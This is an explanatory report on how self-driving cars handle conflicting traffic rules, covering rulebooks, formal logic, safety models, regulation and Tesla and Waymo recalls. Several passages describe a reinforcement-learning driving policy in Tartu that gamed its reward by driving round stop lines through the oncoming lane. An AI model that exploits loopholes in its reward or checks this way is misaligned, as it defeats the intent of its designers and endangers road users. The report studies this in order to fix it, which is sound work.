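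The ranking gives a less sensible answer if the solid line continues for four kilometres. The delay grows to six minutes, but the car still waits, because no amount of delay can outweigh a more important rule. If the engineers swapped the last two rules, the car would cross the line to save a single second. They could instead add a rule against delays of more than 30 seconds and rank it above the rule against crossing the line. The car would then cross in the original example, but wait if the line ended after 300 metres, because the delay would be only 27 seconds. This is more reasonable, but someone has to justify setting the limit at 30 seconds.

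Engineers can also leave two rules unranked. If neither the line nor the delay takes priority, waiting and crossing both rank above squeezing past, but neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. They suggest that national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the important priorities and developers should settle the rest. A country could add its own rules to a shared rulebook, and cars could learn details such as the local passing distance from data while the safety rules kept the highest priority. In the cyclist example, though, people disagree about whether the line or the delay should take priority, and leaving those rules unranked does not settle that.

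### Writing a rule as a formula

A ranking of rules is only as precise as the rules themselves. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to translate traffic law into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Researchers have translated motorway and junction rules from the German traffic code, among others. They usually start with a small part of the law because encoding a whole traffic code is laborious.

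*SanDRA* (2025) quotes the German rule on following distance, under which a driver must generally be able to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A simplified version could read:

G ( vehicle ahead ∧ ¬ O₍₀,₃₎ cut-in ⇒ gap ≥ d )

Here G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and O₍₀,₃₎ means "at least once in the last three seconds". The formula requires a gap of at least d whenever there is a vehicle ahead and nobody has cut in during the last three seconds. This exception is illustrative, and it gives the car time to restore the gap without braking hard. The German rule has only the word "generally", so whoever writes the formula has to decide which exceptions that word covers.

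Signal temporal logic also measures by how much a plan satisfies or violates a formula. If the formula requires a gap of at least 17 metres and the gap falls to 15, the plan scores −2. When two plans both violate the formula, a planner can use these scores to choose the plan with the smaller violation.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) combines these formulas with ranked rules. It compares five plans for dealing with a broken-down vehicle in the lane. The worst plan hits something, and two others get past safely but never return to the lane. The best plan returns to the lane and makes nearly as much progress as the fastest one.

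The planner rounds the violations and combines them into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In the cyclist example, using ordinary decimal digits, waiting might score 0004, crossing the line 0050 and squeezing past 0900. The planner chooses the option with the lowest number. Each rule has a limited number of digits, so even a very long delay cannot change the digit for the solid line.

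### A duty of care in metres

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care instead of from individual traffic rules. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, comes from the driving-technology company Mobileye and formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

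For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe gap between a rear car at speed v and a front car at speed u:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

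Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 10 + 1 + 18 − 6.25, or about 23 metres. The IDM follower described earlier settled at about 19 metres at this speed, which would be too close. If the car responded in half a second, about 14 metres would be enough.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of the model with a computer-checked proof.

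The safe gap depends on assumed values, such as braking rates, that the proof does not set. At 30 metres per second, the gap is 103 metres if the rear car is assumed to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, but 60 metres if the assumed minimum is 6. The model's developers want regulators to set these values, because overly cautious assumptions would bring traffic to a halt. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the model forbids aggressive driving but permits assertive driving, and that the boundary between them depends on what a society accepts.

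Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could also permit the car to cross the line to pass the cyclist. The manoeuvre takes 4.8 seconds. If an oncoming car is also driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the gap between them shrinks by 106 metres in that time. With the same values, and gentler braking of 3 metres per second squared for the oncoming driver, the model requires another 74 metres between the cars at the end. The car therefore needs about 180 metres of clear road. The model's distance rules ignore the line marking, so a car that followed only those rules could cross where the rulebook requires it to wait.

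### Manoeuvres nobody imagined

None of these methods was designed for the red-light trick from Tartu, in which cars drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane. The trick would satisfy a formula that forbids touching the stop line on red, but violate one that forbids entering the junction on red by any route.

A rulebook with the badly written formula might still prevent the trick by accident, because going round the line would break the rule against using the oncoming lane, while waiting would only cause a delay. The distance rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety do not forbid the trick if the junction is empty.

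The late lane change passes these checks more easily. Unless the rulebook includes a rule about timing, a car that moves over two seconds before its turn breaks no rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires enough room for the car behind in the new lane. At 10 metres per second, the 23 metres calculated above would be enough, however close the turn is. The driver behind might still be startled, which none of these checks measures.

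The model is better at handling the case of the simulated car that reversed at a junction to make room for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, and they hold the rolling car responsible.

All three methods can assess an unfamiliar manoeuvre if an existing rule applies to it, but they allow it if no rule does. They are therefore better at detecting known dangers in new forms than at detecting new kinds of danger.

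### What rules do to a learned driver

A planner can use a rulebook to compare plans, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs an action directly. Engineers can either include the rules in the policy's reward function or check its actions as it drives.

Qin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, tried the first approach in CARLA. The policy produced short paths for the car to follow, and its reward included a rulebook that let the car briefly break a minor rule when the situation called for it. This policy learned better and ended up performing better than one trained without the rulebook. But the method was less effective at higher speeds, and Qin reports that the rulebook was difficult to scale up. The result comes from a master's thesis that covered a few simulated situations, so although it shows that the approach can work, it doesn't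 show how well the approach would handle a whole traffic code.

Including rules in a reward also tends to replace a ranking with numerical trade-offs. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each second over the solid line and 0.1 for each second of delay. It would lose 3.6 points by waiting behind the cyclist for 36 seconds and 4.8 by crossing the line, so it waits. If the solid line continued for 600 metres, the car would lose 5.4 points by waiting, so it would cross. Some people would prefer this to the strict ranking, but it means that a long enough delay can outweigh the penalty for any violation.

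Penalties can also reverse the intended priorities. TerraZero, for example, penalizes ignoring a stop sign more heavily than some collisions. Penalties also have no effect on a car that can avoid them, as at Tartu's red lights.

The second approach is to block illegal actions. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the local rules and removes overtaking from its options in a no-passing zone. *SanDRA* checks the actions that a language model proposes against formal traffic rules, because a model that only has the rules in its instructions may misinterpret them. Such a filter can enforce a rule more reliably than a penalty can, if the sensor data and the formal rule are correct. But a car will stay stuck behind a broken-down lorry unless someone has written an exception, and a policy trained without the filter may keep choosing manoeuvres that the filter blocks.

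### The law in late 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires an authorised vehicle to be able to drive itself "safely and legally". A vehicle meets the "legally" standard if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so some risk of breaking a traffic rule is allowed. The Act also requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and at improving road safety overall.

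British law already judges human drivers in similar terms. Driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver is the offence of careless driving, and driving far below it can be the offence of dangerous driving. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that this standard is higher than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

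The Statement of Safety Principles is still unfinished. The department published a draft on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. On 27 November, Salisbury (2026) still described the statement as a draft in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. In December 2025, a minister said the Act would be fully in force in the second half of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025).

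The draft has ten principles. The first requires self-driving vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the fifth requires predictable behaviour, and the seventh requires safe interaction with all road users, especially vulnerable ones such as cyclists. The draft doesn't rank the principles, so it provides no general way to resolve conflicts between them.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving is further along. A UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, and it is now number 185, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. It requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers must support this with a documented safety case, drawing on simulation and tests on tracks and real roads. The vehicles must also comply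 with traffic laws.

The Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027, while Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported that this would take about a month. Early 2027 is more likely, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation.

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, since there is no driver to receive an ordinary ticket. The bill set 1 July 2026 as the starting date. The notice then goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. Repeated violations can therefore be treated as a fault in the system instead of a series of separate offences.

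### Rule, competent driver or outcome?

The traffic rule is the easiest of these standards to apply. Everyone can know it in advance, other road users can plan around it, and a single video may be enough to show that a car broke it. A cyclist who sees a solid line can expect the car behind not to cross it, without knowing anything about the car's software.

But obeying rules does not guarantee good driving. A car can stay within the speed limit on ice and still be dangerous. Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule, as with the delivery truck beside the double yellow line. Rules work best as defaults, and someone should have to justify any exceptions.

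A competent-driver standard can cover situations that the code's drafters didn't foresee. An examiner can also use it to judge a single manoeuvre, by asking what a good driver would have done with the same view of the road. In workshops for the Department for Transport, members of the public readily described careful driving in terms of behaviours such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed.

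They also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a stricter interpretation, based on a driver skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance for the UN regulation that would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Manufacturers could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour, so two of them could reach different answers about the same manoeuvre.

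Comparing a car with a human driver is also harder when their abilities differ, as when the car can see in every direction but can't recognise a hand wave. The standard should therefore compare the care each takes, without requiring the car to move as a person would. Even then, a manoeuvre that only a machine can perform safely may frighten people who judge it by human abilities.

Those who would judge automated drivers by measured outcomes can reply that the purpose is to prevent injuries. If a fleet reliably hurts fewer people, rejecting it for changing lanes in an unusual way seems perverse. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes. Measuring outcomes also reveals harm from driving that is legal and looks competent.

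The main weakness of fatal accident statistics is that they take a long time to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that people cause one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or about one every 30 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 90 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. To show that it is a thousand times safer, it would have to drive 90 billion miles without one.

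Simulation cannot fully establish whether an unusual driving policy is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then install a new policy that very rarely confuses human drivers by doing something odd. If the simulated drivers don't react as confused humans would, the simulator won't predict the resulting crashes. The more unusual a policy's driving is, the less its designers can rely on a simulator they checked with an ordinary policy.

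The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target for similar reasons. Small trials produce too little data, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police records are unreliable. A good average can also hide a worse result for one group, so the draft principles warn against any disproportionate increase in risk to particular road users.

The three standards are most useful at different times. The rule can guide the car before it acts. People can compare the car with a competent driver when deciding which exceptions to allow and when judging a disputed manoeuvre afterwards. Once enough cars have acted on those decisions, outcomes can show whether they were right. None of the standards works well alone, and in the cyclist's case they suggest that the car should wait unless regulators have approved a specific exception.

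### One exception, a whole fleet

Suryana and colleagues point out that people make these trade-offs case by case, while manufacturers have to encode them across all their vehicles. A driver who crosses a solid line to pass a cyclist takes that risk once, but a manufacturer that programs its cars to do the same creates a policy, even if each crossing looks reasonable.

If 100 cars each cross a solid line in this way twice a day, they make 73,000 crossings a year. If one crossing in 50,000 leads to a collision, the fleet would average about three collisions every two years. A fleet of 10,000 cars would average 146 a year. Unlike human drivers, whose mistakes vary, the cars may also share a weakness, such as failing to detect motorcycles in low sun, and repeat the same mistake wherever those conditions occur.

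Copying also makes an exception easier to withdraw. A manufacturer can remove it from its whole fleet with one update, whereas nobody can stop every human driver in a country from rolling through stop signs. For cars that cross the line to pass a cyclist, regulators could specify the maximum cyclist speed, the passing distance and the length of clear road required, and make the manufacturer report every crossing.

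## What happens when automated cars behave unexpectedly on public roads?

When an automated car does something odd on a public road, people outside the company can rarely tell what caused it. Sisask and colleagues could trace the red-light trick in Tartu because they had the reward function, the simulator and hundreds of recordings, whereas a passenger or a police officer usually has only a video.

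Take a robotaxi that crosses a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck. The manoeuvre has at least four possible origins:

- Engineers programmed it, by writing a rule that lets the car pass a stopped vehicle.
- The policy copied it from recordings of people passing delivery trucks.
- Reinforcement learning found it, because waiting behind the truck earned less reward.
- Something failed. The map may have lacked the line, or the cameras may have missed it.

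All four causes would look the same to a bystander. They can also combine, as when a car applies a sensible rule to a wrong prediction of what another driver will do. How engineers fix the behavior depends on its cause. They can edit a rule in an afternoon, but changing a habit learned from recordings or rewards usually requires new training.

### What the companies say about reinforcement learning

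Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human city driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning that used a simple reward. In the most difficult scenes, this reduced collisions and other safety failures by over 38 per cent compared with imitation alone. In a December 2025 blog post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, Waymo said it improves its cars partly through reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a separate model judges the driving.

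Tesla has published less. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, described a single network that turns camera images into driving commands and a learned simulator that Tesla could use for large-scale reinforcement learning.

The British company Wayve began with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues taught a real car to follow a lane on a quiet road by rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. We can infer little from that experiment about Wayve's current system, which has to handle city traffic.

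None of these accounts includes the reward terms or weights for a car now on the road, so an outsider can't run the loophole test that Knox and colleagues propose. That test compares the total reward for what the car did with the total reward for what people expected it to do.

### Tesla's rolling stops

The origin of Tesla's rolling stops is unusually clear because Tesla wrote down the conditions for them. From October 2020, cars with the test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour. According to Tesla's recall report of January 2022, a car could do this only if the owner had turned the function on, the car had a good enough view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Otherwise, the car made a full stop.

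Tesla had deliberately programmed its cars to break the rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, met Tesla twice that month about the function, and Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and switched the function off with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there had been no safety issue because the cars slowed to about 2 miles an hour and continued only when the way was clear. NHTSA was concerned that failing to stop can raise the risk of a crash. The two positions are compatible, because a fleet of this size could easily have no known crashes even if the risk had risen slightly.

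In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. The faults again included entering junctions with stop signs without a full stop, as well as going straight on from a turn-only lane. Early in 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving with a network trained on video clips. If a car made a rolling stop after that change, the cause would be less certain. The network could have copied it from human drivers, who often do this, and engineers could not look up a 5.6-mile-an-hour limit in the code.

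Tesla also still offers assertive driving as an option. In October 2025 it introduced a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its existing Hurry profile. NHTSA asked the company for information about it. Earlier that month, the regulator had opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes or fires, and 23 people were injured. By December 2025 the regulator had counted at least 80 violations.

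The investigation into Teslas running red lights began before Tesla released the Mad Max profile, so the profile cannot explain the violations that prompted the investigation. Tesla says the driver must supervise the car and remains responsible for it, but that doesn't explain why the software ran the lights.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo made its fleet more assertive in 2025. Ludwick, the product director, told Bindley that the change was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy. A car that always lets others go first can hold up the traffic behind it, and a fleet of such cars can do so all over a city. This reason does not show whether Waymo's engineers made the cars more assertive by changing rules, recordings or rewards.

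The shift itself prompted no recall, but police noticed some of the driving. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver.

That same month, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterward, a car waiting behind a school bus would sometimes determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Many observers could reasonably have attributed this behavior to the cars' new assertiveness instead.

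The apparent impatience thus came from a feature intended as courtesy. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then continued. Police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour by mid-November, and Waymo reported no collisions. NHTSA opened its own investigation after a media report that a Waymo had driven out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus.

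Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether it had worked. Most of the violations in the new inquiry happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Either the original explanation was incomplete or the cars had more than one reason to pass a bus.

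### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones for months before California banned them. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. That week, SFist (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said his Waymo had driven through cones at highway speed and swerved round trucks while police chased it.

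Waymo described these 13 entries into work zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the cars had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the work zone, or both. Failing to recognise a work zone is a perception fault, while recognising it but treating another hazard as more important is a fault in the car's priorities, which engineers might have written or training might have produced.

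Waymo's June update improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company changed its software to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

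These events were rare relative to the number of trips. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or roughly 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Eleven incidents in that time is about one for every 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, but Waymo's statements don't give the number of freeway trips. Few passengers would ever experience one of these events, but the fleet had one about every four days, in places where people were working on foot.

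### The traffic break on I-280

The best-known incident involved a "traffic break", which highway patrols in California sometimes use to hold back traffic so that somebody can clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a patrol car driving slowly from side to side across all the lanes with its lights on, while everyone else stays behind it.

The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to remove debris when a Waymo tried to get past. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually stayed in line. Rivers adds that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

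The event happened on Friday 6 November, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. Potter gives the same date. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, put it on Tuesday 10 November, but that was the day a television station shared the video.

Each of the four origins could explain the attempt. Engineers may have written a rule for passing slow vehicles without an exception for traffic breaks. Recordings of human driving contain plenty of overtaking but probably few traffic breaks, so a policy trained on them might copy the overtaking. A reward for progress would favour driving into the gap. Or the car may not have recognised that the patrol cars' lights meant it should stay back.

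Waymo's engineers could probably narrow this down by checking whether the car had identified the patrol cars as police, then replaying the scene without the flashing lights, much as Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines in Tartu.

Whatever the cause, the car should have stayed behind the patrol cars. Officers use a traffic break because the road ahead may be unsafe or have people on it, and a car that gets past could reach those people before they expect traffic. The Waymo's ability to avoid obstacles would reduce that danger, but the officers could not know how well it would work.

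The officers also had to improvise. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to keep an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, but a call is of little use to an officer who has a few seconds to close a gap. Officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, Maxwell reports.

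### The ban and the recalls

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, including by three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The department also mentioned the I-280 incident as background, but based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on the danger to construction workers. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

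Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In a statement quoted at length in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026), the company mentioned the construction zones on Route 101 and said that nobody was hurt, but didn't mention the traffic break.

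On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One is for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month, and meanwhile it kept the cars off freeways. It had also used an interim remedy in the spring, after NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars on faster roads that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

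The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car seems to have stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of view. A human driver would remember being told to wait. Waymo finished updating its software to fix this on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

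Neither recall, as reported, clearly covers what happened on I-280. One involved lanes closed with cones and the other involved junctions, while the I-280 incident involved a line of patrol cars moving along a freeway. Software that handled both of the recall situations perfectly might still try to pass the next traffic break.

### How automated cars differ in ordinary traffic

Incidents like these are a poor guide to how Waymo's cars usually drive. In *SVBRD-LLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared automated and human-driven cars using more than 1,500 hours of roadside video from an area where Waymo operates. They tracked each vehicle's speed, acceleration and lane changes, and had a language model propose rules for telling the two kinds apart. Of the 26 proposed rules, 20 held up when tested on other vehicles.

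The rules describe automated cars as smoother, more cautious and more disciplined about lanes than human drivers. This is consistent with Waymo's shift toward assertive driving, because its cars can be more assertive than before and still be more cautious than most people.

The two groups also overlap considerably, as many people drive in the smooth, careful way that is typical of Waymo's cars. The rules correctly identified 98 per cent of the automated cars and classified 90 per cent of all vehicles correctly. Together with the reported F1 score of 93.3 per cent, which combines missed cars with false alarms, these figures imply that the rules misclassified roughly three in ten human drivers as automated. At that rate, on a street where one car in 20 was automated, people would be driving about 85 per cent of the cars that the rules labelled automated.

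The study covers one company's cars in the places its cameras could see. Li and colleagues do not say whether the smoothness comes from rules, recordings or rewards. They cite research in which human drivers changed their following distance, acceleration and lane changing around automated cars, so some of the difference on a mixed road may come from the human drivers.

### Crash figures and who produced them

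Most of the favourable crash figures come from Waymo. By September 2026 the company was reporting that its cars had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Its earlier research, covering 56.7 million miles, compared 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes. The cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any category, including rear-end collisions.

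Rear-end collisions are a likely result of driving that surprises the person behind. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (2017), university researchers Favarò, Nader and colleagues studied 26 early crashes. Of these, 62 per cent were rear-end collisions, and the automated car was usually the one in front.

This high share could mean that automated cars brake when people don't expect it, or that they avoid other kinds of crashes. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in three of them. If automated cars are also hit from behind three times over the same distance but have only five crashes in all, the share doubles from 30 to 60 per cent. Telling these explanations apart requires the number of rear-end collisions per mile. The cars in that study were also early test vehicles whose software has long been replaced.

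Public totals are independent of the companies' analysis but hard to turn into rates. According to a 2026 paper from the California State Assembly, automated-vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, and Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The two figures can't be combined into a crash rate because they cover different companies and periods. The crash total also doesn't show who caused each crash or how serious it was.

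A fleet can have a good crash record and still repeatedly drive in a dangerous way. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour in its 2025 recall or the closed-lane entries in its 2026 recall, so a comparison of crashes would leave those events out. Regulators still acted on them. They have also opened investigations into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

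### How much the companies explained

The companies' public accounts differ widely in how far they trace a behaviour to its origin.

| Behaviour | What the company explained | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops before 2022 | The exact conditions under which the car could roll through | Little about the cause |
| Waymo's assertive driving | Why the company wanted it | Whether it came from rules, recordings or rewards |
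| Waymo passing school buses in 2025 | Which features interacted, and which software release exposed the problem | Why violations continued after the correction |
| Waymo entering closed lanes | Two possible problems, recognition and priorities | Which one caused each entry, and why entries resumed after the June update |
| Waymo at the traffic break | Nothing specific in its statement on the freeway pause | Which of the four origins applies |

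Only Tesla's rolling stops can be confidently traced to one origin, the rules that engineers wrote. The school-bus filing comes closest to explaining an unintended behaviour because it describes a chain of events that an engineer could test. But it doesn't say whether the new prediction method was learned or how it was trained.

There is no public evidence that the cars learned the behaviour through reinforcement learning in any of these cases. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to some of them, because Waymo uses it and rewards for progress can produce this kind of driving. A video of a car heading for a gap is equally consistent with a badly written rule. Waymo left the field for describing the cause blank on NHTSA's recall form in both the school-bus filing and the July 2026 filing on construction zones.

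## What must an explanation of unfamiliar driving say, and to whom?

When a driverless car stops at a junction and a passenger asks why, "the light was red" is a complete answer because the passenger already knows that drivers must stop at red, that crossing traffic relies on this, and that the car will move again on green. The rule that explains the stop also justifies it, so the passenger doesn't need to ask whether stopping was right.

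Suppose instead that the car swerves into the oncoming lane and back, and the answer is "there was a car behind". This is just as short and may be as true. But the passenger knows no rule connecting a car behind with driving on the wrong side of the road, so they can't tell from the answer whether the swerve was sensible or when to expect another.

### What a fuller explanation contains

When no familiar rule applies, the explanation has to give the information that the rule would have provided. The table shows an example, with invented details, for a robotaxi that crosses a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck.

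| What the explanation gives | Example |
|---|---|
| What the listener expected | The car would wait behind the truck |
| What the car did | It crossed the line for six seconds at 15 kilometres an hour |
| The fact that made the difference | The truck was parked, not queuing |
| What would probably have happened otherwise | The car would have blocked the lane for several minutes |
| Which rule gave way, and why | The ban on crossing the line, because the operator allows an exception for parked vehicles when the opposite lane is clear |
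| How often the strategy has been tested | 4,000 times on public roads without a collision |
| How sure the system is | Very sure that the truck was parked, less sure about the road more than 120 metres ahead |

What the listener expected determines which question the explanation must answer. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes just before a right turn, "because the route turns right here" is true but doesn't explain why the car didn't move over a block earlier, which is what the passenger wanted to know. An answer to "why this and not that?" is called a contrastive explanation, and different listeners may need different contrasts. An engineer, for example, might ask why the policy changed lanes late for left turns but early for most right turns.

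The testing record lets a listener judge a strategy they have never seen. By the rule of three, 4,000 crossings without a collision suggest a collision rate below about one in 1,300. That is some reassurance, but much less than a listener might take from "4,000 times without a collision".

An explanation should also separate confidence in what the car detected from confidence in why it acted. A car might identify the parked truck with near certainty even though its engineers can't say whether the car passed it because it was parked or because it was slow.

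### Causes and justifications

The cause of an action is what produced it, while a justification is a reason why it was acceptable. Suryana and colleagues make this distinction in their interviews with 18 experts, using "reasons" to mean considerations that justify an action, not the motives behind it. They sorted the experts' answers into thirteen categories, including safety, traffic law, comfort, fairness, local customs, emissions and giving a human driver enough warning to take over.

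These categories are useful for debating what a car should do, but they don't explain why a particular car did something. Some experts cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist on the road with a solid line, while others cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. A car that announces "for your safety" could therefore be about to do either. The interviews show which reasons experts consider relevant, but with 18 participants, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, they can't show how common each reason is among the public.

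An explanation can correctly identify the cause of an action that has no justification. Tartu's engineers can explain that some cars drove round red lights because the penalty depended on a stop line that didn't cover the oncoming lane. This explanation is useful for repairing the reward function, but it doesn't justify the driving.

The opposite mistake, presenting a valid justification as the cause, is harder to notice. Suppose a Tartu car on a side road waits for another car, and its passenger is told that it stopped because of the stop line. The law does require a stop there, but the line probably didn't cause it, because hiding the stop lines had almost no effect on which car gave way. A passenger who believed the explanation would expect the car to stop at the next line even with no other traffic, when it might drive straight through.

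### A tailgater in the simulator

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the Gigaflow policy in pairs of scenes that differed only in how one scripted vehicle behaved. In one pair, that vehicle followed the policy's car. The policy's car briefly entered the oncoming lane when the follower accelerated, but took a different path when the follower kept a constant speed.

Since everything else was the same, the test supports the claim that the following vehicle's behaviour caused the difference in this scene. The researchers don't say how many times they ran each version. The policy gives each of its twelve actions a probability, so unless the simulator always chose the most likely action, repeated runs would help rule out chance.

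Even this claim needs careful wording, because the policy receives the position, heading, size and speed of nearby vehicles but not their acceleration, and its network has no memory of earlier moments. So it can't have reacted to the acceleration itself, only to its results, such as a higher speed and a smaller gap. "The car behind was close and going faster than this one" is therefore a better description of what the policy could detect than "the car behind accelerated".

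The test also does not show whether the manoeuvre prevented a crash. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a car that stops for pedestrians. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" identifies the cause of the stop, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" gives the reason for it.

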